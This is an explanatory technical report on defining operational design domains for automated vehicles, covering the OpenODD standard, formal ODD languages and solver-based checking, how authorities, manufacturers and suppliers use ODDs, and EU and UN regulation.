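ASAM (2022) announced the concept on 1 February 2022, aiming to let people share, compare and reuse ODDs. Khastgir, who wrote the 2020 British taxonomy, proposed the project to turn the concept into a standard, and work began that August. ASAM's project page dates the public review to January 2024 but asks for comments by 17 February 2025, so the review seems to have been delayed by about a year.

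The concept paper did not settle on a syntax. It tried out two, and both had to express rules such as a speed limit of 60 km/h in heavy rain:

```
keep(weather.rain in [heavy] => speed in [0..60]kph)
SUITABLE rain.heavy WHEN speed < 60
```

The top line uses OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM's language for test scenarios, in which the arrow means "implies". The bottom line is closer to English and follows the database idea. They are meant to be equivalent, but the top line allows exactly 60 km/h and the bottom line does not. Elsewhere in the concept paper, "too cold" means below 20°C in one syntax and below −20°C in the other. A syntax checker would accept all of these, because each is a valid rule.

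Version 1.0.0 came out on 3 April 2025 and is free to download. According to ASAM (2025), its core is a data model that does not depend on any file format and is written in UML, a diagram notation for software. The model defines the parts of an ODD, including taxonomies and modules. A module is a named group of conditions that the ODD includes or excludes, and writers can combine small modules into larger ones.

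The standard then specifies how to write the model down in several forms:

- **YAML**, a plain text format that shows structure by indentation
- **Tables**, such as spreadsheets and CSV files
- **OpenSCENARIO DSL**, the current name of the scenario language in the top line above

Every form represents the same model, so software can translate between them. A safety engineer could review an ODD as a spreadsheet while the simulation team loads it as YAML or writes it in the same language as its scenarios. The model also covers the operational domain (OD), the target operational domain (TOD) and the current operational domain (COD), so a program can compare the conditions at a place or moment with an ODD in the same terms.

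ASAM names 21 organisations as authors. Volkswagen, which has used OpenODD, is the only car manufacturer among them. Most of the others are research institutes, suppliers such as Bosch and DENSO, and makers of simulation tools. Oxfordshire County Council joined the project but is not listed as an author.

OpenODD does not prescribe a taxonomy. Shakeri (2024), in slides for the German Aerospace Center, notes that ASAM did not intend to develop another one. Under the concept paper, an ODD needs only a reference to a taxonomy and a statement of whether the mode is permissive or restrictive. A mining company can therefore use the format with mining attributes, and a Chinese manufacturer can use it with those of GB/T 45312. Leaving the choice of taxonomy open was probably the only way to get people with different taxonomies to agree on a format, but a receiver who lacks the sender's taxonomy may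 be unable to interpret a valid file.

Other companies have begun to build tools for the format. Cognisarc offers an editor that, according to its *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation*, lets engineers choose attributes and units from menus and then produces YAML. The editor writes the taxonomy and the modules to separate files, so a customer needs both. Each condition has an "active" switch, but according to *YAML Generation in OpenODD DSL*, the exported file contains every condition of an active module, whether its switch is on or off. A customer who is sent the file therefore also receives the conditions that the engineer switched off.

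### The motorway example as a module

As a set of modules, the six conditions that the manufacturer and the supplier agreed on for the motorway system could look like this, with daylight written as more than 2,000 lux:

```yaml
basic_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type:
      - motorway
    central_barrier: true
    illuminance: "> 2000 lx"
    rainfall_rate: "<= 2.5 mm/h"
    vehicle_speed: "<= 100 km/h"

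roadworks_present:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    roadworks: true

too_fast_in_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall_rate: "> 0 mm/h"
    vehicle_speed: "> 80 km/h"

motorway_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - basic_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - roadworks_present
    - too_fast_in_rain
```

The layout and keywords follow the input format of VeriODD, a checking tool by Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025). They based the format on a manufacturer's internal material and have so far only partly aligned it with OpenODD's YAML. The attribute names are made up for this example.

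"INCLUDE_AND" means that all the conditions below it must hold. "EXCLUDE_OR" means that the car is outside the ODD if any of the modules below it applies. The rule "if it rains, drive at 80 km/h or less" is written as a forbidden combination of rain and speeds above 80 km/h, which is equivalent and easier to write in this form.

An entry such as "> 12 m" needs quotation marks in YAML, because a general YAML reader would otherwise take the ">" as the start of a block of text and reject the entry. The published VeriODD example omits the quotation marks, and the tool accepts it because it has its own parser. Two tools can therefore both be described as using YAML and still be unable to read each other's files.

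The same ODD as a logical formula is:

```
inside = (road = motorway) ∧ barrier ∧ (light > 2000)
         ∧ (rain ≤ 2.5) ∧ (speed ≤ 100)
         ∧ ¬roadworks
         ∧ ¬((rain > 0) ∧ (speed > 80))
```

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true exactly when a situation is inside the ODD. Its last line is equivalent to "it is dry, or the speed is at most 80".

The formula has no term for bridges, so the presence of a bridge cannot make it false. The definition is therefore permissive, whatever the two companies intended. A restrictive definition would need another term for every attribute in the taxonomy that the companies did not mention, and software would have to add those terms from the taxonomy file.

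### A car at 95 km/h in light rain

Suppose a car with this system is driving at 95 km/h on a bright enough day, and it starts to rain at 1 mm/h. A program checks the COD by putting the current values into the formula one by one.

| Rule | Current value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The road is a motorway | Motorway | True |
| There is a central barrier | Present | True |
| Light is above 2,000 lux | 8,000 lux | True |
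| Rain is at most 2.5 mm/h | 1 mm/h | True |
| Speed is at most 100 km/h | 95 km/h | True |
| There are no roadworks | None | True |
| In rain, speed is at most 80 km/h | 1 mm/h and 95 km/h | **False** |

Only the rule about rain and speed fails, but that puts the car outside its ODD because "and" joins all the rules. The rain and speed values would each have passed on their own, so a program that checked every attribute separately would have missed the problem.

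It helps to know which rule failed, because the car can correct this failure by slowing to 80 km/h but can only hand over or stop for roadworks. A result of "outside" alone would not distinguish the two. VeriODD checks whichever modules the user selects, so an engineer can find the failure by testing them separately. Here "basic_conditions" would pass, leaving the two exclusions to test.

### Formal languages for ODDs

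Researchers were working on ODD languages before OpenODD existed. The best known is a two-level language from the University of Warwick and its partners, published in two papers in 2021. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* describes the upper level, presented by Irvine and colleagues, as a structured form of English for regulators and system engineers. It combines a model of the domain with the same three kinds of statement as ISO 34503, as might be expected, since Khastgir worked on both the language and the standard.

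The lower level is a program-like version with exact meanings. The second paper, *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021), designs it so that an ODD specification determines for every situation whether it is inside or outside the ODD. The language can import existing taxonomies, express uncertainty and acceptable risk, and restrict how a company that integrates a component may use it. This would suit a Tier 1 supplier, which could attach the conditions to its camera software rather than rely on the manufacturer to read the manual. The paper illustrates the language with a worked example.

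Shakeri objects that their definitions depend on "situation" and "facts", which they never properly define. His alternative, in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), begins with the operational domain and works as follows:

1. Each attribute has a type, which fixes the values it can take. Road type might be "motorway", "regional" or "rural", the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a number.
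2. An "interpretation" gives each attribute a value at a particular time and place.
3. A statement compares an attribute with a value, for example "road type = motorway", and is therefore true or false at that time and place.
4. An ODD specification is a collection of such statements. It is finite, although the ODD it describes may contain infinitely many situations.

The time and place are the most useful part, because it may be raining at 1 mm/h at the car but not in the tunnel 300 metres ahead. A system that can check the same condition at a point further along the road can predict that it is about to leave its ODD, as ISO recommends.

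Shakeri's paper is conceptual and includes no software or test runs. Its deliberately simple example is a system for motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", at up to 60 km/h. The formal version changes the pedestrian rule to "presence of pedestrian = false", which is a different condition. If somebody walks along the hard shoulder anyway, the system is still inside its ODD under the English version but outside it under the formal one. Writing the rule formally requires somebody to choose between the two conditions, but the notation does not determine which is right.

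Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a template in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. An engineer fills in the template to create an ODD, and Pkl checks the entries and can export the result as JSON or YAML. The template allows lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, for example, so Pkl would reject 32 metres typed by mistake. Values the engineer does not change keep their defaults.

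The template sets an upper speed limit of 30, with no unit given in the excerpts. A limit of 30 km/h is very different from one of 30 m/s (108 km/h), but the range check could not distinguish them. The OpenODD concept paper made units compulsory for this sort of reason.

### Checking with a logic solver

VeriODD automates a check that engineers previously did by hand. It takes an ODD and a COD, both in YAML. It parses both files, translates their contents into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for logic solvers, and passes the result to Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft. Z3 looks for values that make all the formulas true at the same time, and reports "SAT" (satisfiable) if such values exist and "UNSAT" if they do not. VeriODD can also print the ODD as a formula like the one above for people to review.

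The VeriODD paper uses a parking assistant as its running example. The assistant supports curved parking areas longer than 12 metres, unless the surface has a puddle or snow and the area is also on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The COD is a snow-covered, curved area of 13 metres on the hard shoulder. Its length and curve meet the requirements, but snow on the shoulder is excluded, so the solver returns UNSAT.

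The solver does not check units. The condition in the ODD is "> 12 m", but the solver receives only "> 12", and the COD gives the length as 13 with no unit. If a sensor reported the length in feet, 13 would still pass, although 13 feet is only about four metres.

Rafie and colleagues ran the tool on the parking example and on confidential material from a manufacturer, and report that it worked as intended on both. They also wrote 145 tests that compare its translations with the expected output. These tests are good evidence that the tool translates correctly, but they cannot show that the ODD is what the manufacturer meant. Finally, they measured run time for 10 to 5,000 CODs, using one ODD with 6 variables and another with 1,000 variables. Run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of CODs, because the tool starts a new solver for each COD.

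This makes VeriODD promising for sorting large batches of recordings. The evidence for using it inside a moving car is weaker, because the measurements cover the whole process on a batch, not how quickly a vehicle would notice a change. A car that knows every value only has to make the seven comparisons in the table, which doesn't require a solver.

The solver is more valuable for finding contradictions in the ODD itself. Without any COD, VeriODD can check whether any situation satisfies the ODD. This would have exposed the restrictive reading of "the system drives on motorways in good weather", which excludes both day and night. But the check only catches an ODD that no situation satisfies. If somebody added a rule that the motorway system must drive at 90 km/h or more in rain, no speed in rain would then be allowed, yet the ODD would pass because dry situations would still satisfy it. Engineers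 would have to repeat the check for rain, tunnels and every other condition they care about.

### Finding gaps in the training data

Suppliers of perception software may benefit most when choosing data. Rabe proposes to describe an ODD formally as a set of scenarios and to link each scenario to the recordings that show it. A program could then find scenarios with too few recordings and remove recordings that the ODD doesn't need. Rabe intends to test this on three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. In the abstract, Rabe promises much smaller datasets with no loss of performance, but the paper lists the experiments that would demonstrate this among the next steps.

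The OpenODD concept paper has a similar idea for test scenarios. Engineers divide each condition into classes, treat every combination of classes as a bin, and require a minimum number of examples in each bin, such as ten. If the supplier in the motorway example uses two classes of rain (none and light), five of speed, three of traffic density and four directions of the sun, there are 120 bins. The rule about rain and speed excludes the 12 bins with rain at 80 to 100 km/h, and the other 108 need 1,080 recordings. Every further attribute with three classes triples the number. A machine-readable ODD makes the counting easy, but it does not reduce the cost of collecting the missing recordings.

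### Values that the car cannot measure

The table for the car at 95 km/h assumed an exact rainfall rate of 1 mm/h. An ordinary windscreen sensor detects water on the glass, not the rainfall rate, and any measurement has an error. If the car measures 2.4 mm/h with a possible error of 0.3 mm/h, the formula returns "inside" although the true value may be 2.7 mm/h. OpenODD's concept paper requires a yes-or-no boundary even in such cases and makes probability and uncertainty optional. A careful developer could make the car leave automated mode at 2.2 mm/h, but the system would then go unused in some of the conditions it was designed for.

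The concept paper also suggests measuring how often the car misjudges whether it is inside its ODD. A false positive means that the car wrongly determines it is inside, which is the dangerous error. A false negative only makes the system unavailable when it could have driven. Developers can also measure how long the car takes to detect that it has left the ODD. These measurements are not part of the ODD, so two cars with identical ODD files could perform quite differently.

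Another solution is to evaluate the ODD attributes outside the car. The NDS Association, which maintains a map standard for vehicles, describes a system in which a server does this using road data, reports from other vehicles and, where necessary, human supervision. The server then sends the car "allowed" or "prohibited" for each road or lane. It could account for heavy rain several kilometres ahead, which no sensor on the car can detect. But in the motorway example, the same lane in the same rain is inside the ODD at 75 km/h and outside it at 95 km/h, so the car would still have to apply the speed rule itself.

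### Missing values

Suppose also that the rain sensor fails while the car is travelling at 95 km/h, so the COD has no entry for rain. If a program uses a solver to check whether the ODD can be satisfied with this COD, the solver is free to choose a value for rain. It picks zero and returns SAT, even if it is raining.

Rafie and colleagues do not discuss incomplete CODs, but the check they describe would behave like this unless the tool rejected such a file first. It would be safer to check whether any value of the missing attribute could put the car outside its ODD. Here, 1 mm/h would, so the car cannot be confirmed as inside. A developer would also have to decide what a car should do when the result is "unknown". Stopping every time a sensor fails to report for a second would itself be dangerous, and the format does not specify how long an old value remains valid.

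### Two taxonomies in one format

OpenODD gives companies a shared syntax for describing an ODD, but not shared definitions of the terms they use. The concept paper contains two definitions of "light rain". In its list of parameters, which comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the limit is 2.5 mm/h. In an example of how to add an attribute, it is 5 mm/h with drops smaller than a millimetre. If the manufacturer uses one definition and the supplier the other, both files are valid, and a program that compares them by name will report that they agree, even though rain of 4 mm/h would be inside one ODD and outside the other.

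Companies can avoid this by exchanging numbers instead of names, since "at most 2.5 mm/h" means much the same in any taxonomy once they agree on how to average the rate. Conditions without numbers, such as "motorway", still need a conversion table.

The opposite mistake is possible as well, where a program finds a conflict that doesn't exist. The concept paper compares the ODD of a city, which lists a top speed of 60 km/h, with that of a vehicle, which lists 50 km/h. The city's number describes other traffic and the vehicle's number describes the vehicle, so the car may be perfectly able to drive there, as long as it can cope with others going at 60. Both entries are called "speed". (The vehicle fails the comparison anyway, because it cannot handle cyclists, fog, snow or dense traffic.)

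Changes to a taxonomy also affect the two modes differently. Suppose a company writes a permissive ODD using a list that ends at "thunderstorm", and somebody later adds "cloudburst". Under the concept paper's rules, the system is now supposed to handle cloudbursts, although nobody has changed its ODD. A restrictive ODD would still exclude them, which is one reason ASAM recommends that mode. In both modes, the receiver needs to know which edition of the taxonomy the sender used. The British taxonomy already has two editions, from 2020 and 2025.

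## How would a shared definition help companies and authorities work together?

Several organisations use an operational design domain (ODD) before a vehicle carries passengers. An authority describes the place, a manufacturer states what its vehicle can handle, and a Tier 1 supplier turns that into requirements for sensors and training data. A test laboratory then chooses scenarios, and an operator decides where and when the service runs. ISO 34503 is intended for all of them. According to its introduction, governments and operators can refer to a minimum set of ODD attributes when they buy a service, and component suppliers can use the same attributes in their specifications.

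### The authority describes the place

Solihull Council and the regional transport body for the English West Midlands have drafted a specification for buying driverless public transport, which any British buyer could adapt to its own route. The *Automated Public Transport Service (APTS) Specification* (West Midlands Combined Authority, 2025) includes an example of a target operational domain (TOD) that uses ISO's definition and nearly identical headings.

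Shared headings save work for both companies and authorities. Solihull Council's *Welcome to our draft Automated Public Transport Services (APTS) specification* describes the idea as "commission once, adapt for many". Suppliers would face one set of expectations instead of a new, vaguely written one from every council.

The entries under the headings are less uniform. Lane widths (2.5 to 3.25 metres) and gradients (up to 10%) are given as numbers, but weather is described in words. The service should run normally in light rain, drizzle and light snow, more slowly in moderate rain, fog or snow, and not at all in heavy snow, black ice, flooding or gales. Heavy rain is in none of these groups, so a bidder would have to ask about it. The entries for special structures, temporary structures and connectivity are blank. Potholes and wet tarmac are listed under "Particulates", where ISO puts fog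 and dust, and festivals are listed under "Subject Vehicle", ISO's term for the automated vehicle.

These faults are in an example that buyers are supposed to replace, and the partners published the draft to collect comments. But the weather entry has a deeper problem, because it mixes a description of the place with rules for the service. A bidder needs to know how often heavy snow falls in Solihull and, separately, what the council wants the vehicles to do when it does.

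The council can change some conditions along the route to fit a bidder's ODD. The draft makes the council, as buyer, responsible for road markings, road surfaces and vegetation, so it can repaint lane markings if the ODD requires clear ones.

### Comparing the place with the vehicle

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* treats the operational domain as the set of all possible combinations of attribute values. With three attributes, one member of the set might be "motorway, rain at 1 mm/h, no roadworks". An ODD is a subset of this, and so is the TOD of a particular place. The vehicle can serve the whole place if every combination in the TOD is also in the ODD:

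```
full coverage:  TOD ⊆ ODD
the gap:        TOD \ ODD   (in the place, but not in the design)
```

This example uses the motorway system from the earlier examples and a hypothetical authority whose motorways all have a central barrier, with rain of up to 7.5 mm/h and occasional roadworks.

| Condition | The authority's motorways | The system's ODD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Up to 7.5 mm/h | Up to 2.5 mm/h | From 2.5 to 7.5 mm/h |
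| Roadworks | Occasional | None | Every stretch with roadworks |
| Light | Not stated | Over 2,000 lux | Night, dusk and some overcast days |
| Central barrier | Everywhere | Required | None |

The authority never mentioned light, but its motorways stay open at night. The cautious default for an ODD is restrictive mode, which excludes whatever the writer leaves out, but for a TOD it is permissive mode, which assumes that whatever the writer leaves out does occur. If the authority wrote its TOD in restrictive mode, a program would treat its motorways as having no night and report a better match than there is.

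Speed also needs care because the vehicle controls its own speed, while the rain depends on the place. The comparison should therefore count a situation as covered if the ODD permits at least one speed in it. For example, the system may drive at up to 80 km/h in 1 mm/h of rain, so that situation is covered even though 100 km/h in the same rain is not.

The comparison shows which conditions the ODD does not cover, but not how often they occur. The ODD covers a third of the authority's rainfall range but probably far more than a third of its rainy hours, because light rain is more common than heavy rain. The company and the authority would need weather records and a calendar of roadworks to work out how many hours a year the system could drive.

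### Three ways to deal with the gap

The manufacturer could extend the ODD by raising the rain limit to 7.5 mm/h, just inside the British class for moderate rain. The manufacturer would need new training data and new tests, and the authority would have to wait for them. Adding roadworks would be a much bigger extension, because the layout differs at every site.

The operator could **restrict the service** by running only in daylight, avoiding stretches with roadworks and suspending it when more than light rain is forecast. This is quick and needs no new engineering, but it suits roadworks and darkness better than showers, which are harder to predict.

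The third option is to let the vehicle start and rely on a fallback manoeuvre when it meets a condition outside its ODD. ISO requires some such mechanism anyway, but it is poorly suited to routine use. If a shower crosses a busy motorway, every vehicle with the same limit may try to stop at about the same time, and each has to finish the manoeuvre in rain heavier than its design allows.

A sensible agreement would probably combine all three, with a restriction for roadworks and night, an extended ODD for moderate rain, and the fallback for whatever the forecast missed. With a shared taxonomy, the parties can write it as changes to a few named attributes, but they still have to decide who pays for the extra tests and how many cancelled journeys are acceptable.

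### Which of the two should be larger?

Clause 5 of ISO 34503 describes the TOD as the larger set in some places and the ODD as the larger set in others. Part of the problem is that ISO uses "TOD" in two senses. In one paragraph it means the real-world conditions that a system may experience, and in another it means a description or specification of an environment.

For procurement and permits, the useful interpretation is that the ODD must contain the TOD. The authority writes a finite list of conditions, and ISO suggests treating it as a requirement that every system's ODD has to meet. A bidder whose ODD doesn't cover the whole list either fails or has to propose one of the measures above. A bidder can pass this test because it compares two documents.

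ISO says that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in a TOD. For example, there may be a mattress in the middle lane even though neither the ODD nor the TOD definition includes one. Safety engineers therefore have to assume that the vehicle will leave its ODD at some point, even if it passed the authority's comparison, and design the fallback accordingly.

If the two are confused, an authority could read "the TOD will often be a superset" as permission to accept a vehicle with large gaps, and a manufacturer that has passed the comparison could take its fallback less seriously. The ambiguity has carried over into FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated mobility, which repeats ISO's note that a TOD may have conditions outside the ODD and refers readers to Clause 5 for further clarification.

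### From the vehicle to the camera

The manufacturer next gives the Tier 1 supplier the ODD and a task, such as recognising a stationary car in time to stop behind it. Suppose the vehicle needs one second to react and can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop.

| Situation inside the ODD | Top speed | Distance needed |
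|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 100 km/h | 83 m |
| Rain of up to 2.5 mm/h | 80 km/h | 72 m |
| Rain has stopped, road still wet | 100 km/h | 105 m |

A supplier that considered only "dry" and "rain" would design a camera system for 83 metres, which is 22 metres too short for a wet road after a shower. That case needs the longest distance because, as noted earlier, the lower speed limit ends with the rain while the road stays wet. A shared taxonomy helps because someone going through the list would come across the wet road.

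The taxonomy doesn't specify the reaction time, how hard the vehicle brakes or how reliably the camera must recognise the car. The companies have to negotiate those, and the result can affect the authority. If the manufacturer extends the ODD to 7.5 mm/h of rain and keeps the speed at 80 km/h, the distance stays at 72 metres, but the camera has to see that far through three times as much rain. If the manufacturer reduces the speed to 60 km/h, the distance falls to 44 metres, but the authority would have to accept vehicles travelling at 60 km/h on a motorway.

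Aircraft engineers handle this step more systematically. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how to pass the operational domain down through the layers of a design, as engineers do with requirements, so that each subsystem has its own ODD. In a car, the camera could have a narrower ODD than the vehicle if a radar covered the rest. The manufacturer would have to tell the supplier which conditions each sensor had to cover.

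The supplier then has to match its training images to the ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a tool that builds an ODD from recorded conditions and scores how well a new sample fits it. The tool reads labels in ASAM's OpenLABEL format, among others. A supplier could use such a tool to compare the conditions in its images with the ones the manufacturer asked for. Because the scores are graded, somebody still has to choose the score at which a sample counts as outside the ODD.

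### The test laboratory and the operator

The laboratory receives the ODD and looks for scenarios that fit it. It rarely has enough of its own, because organisations usually collect scenarios in one region or country. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes an attempt to pool scenarios from existing databases. Each database has its own structure and formats, so the European project SUNRISE developed a "federation layer" that gives users a single point of access. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the scenarios cover a given ODD.

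*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) shows how a shared taxonomy helps a laboratory measure coverage. If a manufacturer defines its ODD according to ISO 34503, the laboratory can use the matching labels in ISO 34504, a related standard for categorising scenarios. But it still has to choose which labels to count and how many to require for each category of scenario. If it counts weather and road labels separately, for example, it could find full coverage of both without a single recording of a van cutting in on a wet motorway.

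The authority's TOD also helps the laboratory choose which conditions outside the ODD to test. The possibilities are endless, but the laboratory can focus on those within the TOD, because the vehicle will meet them. In the example, these are roadworks, darkness and rain of 2.5 to 7.5 mm/h.

An authority cannot estimate risk from test results alone. Op den Camp and de Gelder calculate risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the probability and the severity of a crash, then adding up the results over the whole ODD. Scenario frequencies vary by place, so figures from Dutch motorways may not hold for Swedish ones, even if both countries use the same labels.

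Finally, the operator turns the ODD into a service area. The NDS Association's map format lets a road's "allowed" or "prohibited" marking vary by time of day or day of the week. The operator in the motorway example could prohibit a stretch during night-time roadworks and allow it again in the morning. The system must not start on a prohibited road under any circumstances, and on an allowed road the vehicle still checks conditions with its own sensors. The format does not specify how to choose the markings, so the operator, the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on who decides and how quickly a change must reach the vehicles.

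The West Midlands draft also requires the operator to keep a replacement service ready for conditions outside the ODD, for example with human drivers, and to test it regularly. Diversions must be agreed in advance and fit the vehicle's ODD. A narrow ODD is therefore expensive for a service meant partly to cut operating costs. If the ODD excludes rain, for example, the operator has to keep drivers available for every wet day.

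### What organisations have exchanged so far

Most of this chain is still only planned. *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready*, a February 2022 press release from the University of Warwick, gives the example of a city that publishes a description of its centre in the OpenODD format. Manufacturers would use the file to find out whether their vehicles may drive there and which tests they need. The press release appeared three years before the first full version of OpenODD, and it calls the city's description an ODD, although in ISO's terms it would be a TOD.

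The West Midlands draft is the closest of the documented cases to that example, but it is a template with tables for human readers and has not been used in a completed tender. In October 2025 its reference list still included ISO/TR 4804, which ISO had withdrawn in April, and described PAS 1883 as a taxonomy, as in the edition that BSI had withdrawn in March. The partners planned to adopt a final version in spring 2026. Under their proposed process, bidders would go through up to five stages of demonstrations before the tender. These demonstrations would be a good test of whether different companies interpret the same TOD the same way.

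Work on scenario databases has got further. The SUNRISE project ran from September 2022 to August 2025, and CORDIS, the EU's information service on research projects, lists a framework for searching external databases among the project's results. The CORDIS summary describes what the framework is designed to do but gives no figures on its use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook*, a type approval authority, the kind of body that decides whether a vehicle may go on sale, has successfully demonstrated the project's overall method. That is encouraging, but it does not show that a manufacturer's ODD reached the authority intact.

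ASAM reports on a project that used three ASAM standards to put recorded scenarios into one set of files. The files describe roads and traffic, so they show that a common format works for scenarios, but exchanging ODDs is a slightly different problem.

The most detailed account is *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025), which follows SUNRISE's method from start to finish for a lorry that reverses into a loading dock by itself. The researchers, from the Swedish institute RISE, planned to use the ODD to search a database for scenarios, but no database was available, so they wrote one scenario themselves, based on recordings of a full-size lorry and advice from an experienced driver. They ran 200 variations in simulation and 17 with a 1:14 scale model lorry. One team did nearly all the work, so the demonstration could not show whether a second organisation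 would have read the ODD in the same way.

The team generated test conditions from the ISO-based template by Skoglund and colleagues and compared them with what each test environment could reproduce. The simulation was not accurate enough for a camera facing low sun, because lens flare depends on the shape and coating of the real lens, so those tests have to take place outdoors. A laboratory could usefully pass this result back to a manufacturer.

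## Does the law require a common form of definition?

The law does not so far require a common form of definition. The EU and the United Nations require a manufacturer to tell the approval authority what its operational design domain (ODD) is, but they let the manufacturer decide how to describe it.

This is a duty to declare an ODD, which lets the authority test the vehicle within the stated limits and hold the company to them. A duty to use a common form would also prescribe the attributes, the units and the meaning of anything the company leaves out. The EU's example of an environmental limit is "no snow", and a company can declare a limit in those words. ISO 34503 puts falling snow under weather and lying snow under the road surface, so a company required to use ISO's form would also have to decide whether its car may drive on a snowy road under a clear sky.

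### Lane keeping on motorways

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which do the driving on motorway-type roads while a person stays ready to take over. The regulation itself sets part of the ODD. According to the text on MarkLines, a car industry information service, drivers can activate such a system only on roads "where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited" and where a physical barrier separates traffic in opposite directions. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

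The regulation describes the road by its features, so it does not matter what each country calls it. Within the regulation's limits, each manufacturer sets its own. The French ministry directorate DGITM quotes the requirement that the system be free from unreasonable risks within its design domain and "declared boundaries". One company can exclude heavy rain and another all rain, and this wording does not specify how either should express the exclusion.

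Foreign authorities also have to understand the description, because countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. Under a proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the manufacturer would send authorities "brief details" of the system and its ODD before applying. The authority handling the application would then inform every country where the system can be active, at least 30 days before granting approval, and those countries would have 30 days to comment. A familiar format would help them interpret the ODD in that time, but the summary does not mention one.

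Britain already has a second check of this kind. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that approvals under Regulation No. 157 that include the United Kingdom in their ODD should qualify for the government's list of self-driving vehicles, but officials decide case by case. Including the United Kingdom in the ODD is therefore enough to trigger the British review. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to replace the list with an authorisation system.

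### Three lists in one EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (August 2022) sets the EU's rules for vehicles that need no driver. It covers transport within a predefined area, transport between two fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. It defines the ODD almost exactly as SAE does.

The manufacturer has to describe the ODD in several documents. In the information document, the entry for the ODD consists only of the heading "Operational design domain/Boundary conditions", and the Commission did not prescribe a form for the description. A fuller documentation package has to cover speed, road type, countries or areas, road conditions and environmental conditions. An operating manual sets out the restrictions for the owner and the operator of the service.

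Another part of the regulation lists seven conditions that the vehicle itself must recognise, including fog and lane markings. An appendix on test scenarios divides the ODD into scenery elements, environmental conditions, dynamic elements and operational constraints. The first three are also the top-level headings of the British taxonomy of 2020 and of ISO 34503, which came out a year after the regulation. The drafters presumably knew these terms, but they used them only to explain how to derive scenarios.

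The three lists overlap but don't match. The documentation package includes maximum speed, which is not among the seven conditions, but omits time of day, which is. Other road users appear only in the appendix. A company that merged all three lists would still have no thresholds, because the regulation lists "precipitation (rain, snow)" without classes or units.

The missing thresholds matter because the declared ODD has legal effects. When the vehicle reaches a boundary of its ODD, it must carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop. Authorities skip standard test scenarios that fall outside the ODD, but the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is safe in every condition inside it, including those not tested. If a company declares "no heavy rain" without a numerical threshold, it is unclear when the vehicle has to stop and which tests it has to pass.

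Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, confirm that the Commission left the form open on purpose. Their guidance, which is voluntary, leaves the way of defining the ODD to the manufacturer, who has to justify the choice to the authority. Whatever form the company picks, its evidence must show that the vehicle complies in the actual locations included in the ODD. This works in both directions:

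- If the company adds a location, the authority has to amend the approval and may need further tests.
- Once the authority has approved a location, nobody should need to test again whether the vehicle can drive there safely.

Local transport authorities can still require a permit for the service. They may ask the operator how the vehicle will cope with the conditions they expect, as long as they don't duplicate the type approval. A city would then have to compare its own description of its streets with an ODD in whatever form the manufacturer chose. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that companies and authorities talk early, which is sensible but also suggests that the documents alone are not enough.

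### Parking, and who is in the car

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised the European Commission's rules on valet parking. The 2022 text referred to "predefined parking facilities", while the new text refers to parking "within an operational design domain". The regulation also sets a speed ceiling of 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to choose a maximum speed below that to suit the particular car park, for example one with narrow lanes.

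Under the amendment, the ODD description determines whether people may be in the car while it parks itself. If they may not, the system must work only when no people or animals are in the car. The EU therefore treats the presence of occupants as part of the ODD, at least for parking, although many engineers want to restrict the ODD to the car's surroundings.

Second, the car may carry on if it only "appears to leave the ODD", for instance because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside. The Commission gives no time limit for this. The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. A car park operator could cause such a change by moving a barrier.

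### The UN rules adopted in 2026

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, UN Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within the six months allowed by the formal notification of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect in about a month.

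It has a counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that belong to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides whether to adopt the text into national law. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, environmental conditions and "key dynamic elements", such as other road users. These categories are similar to ISO's headings, except that the draft lists geography separately. The description supports a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

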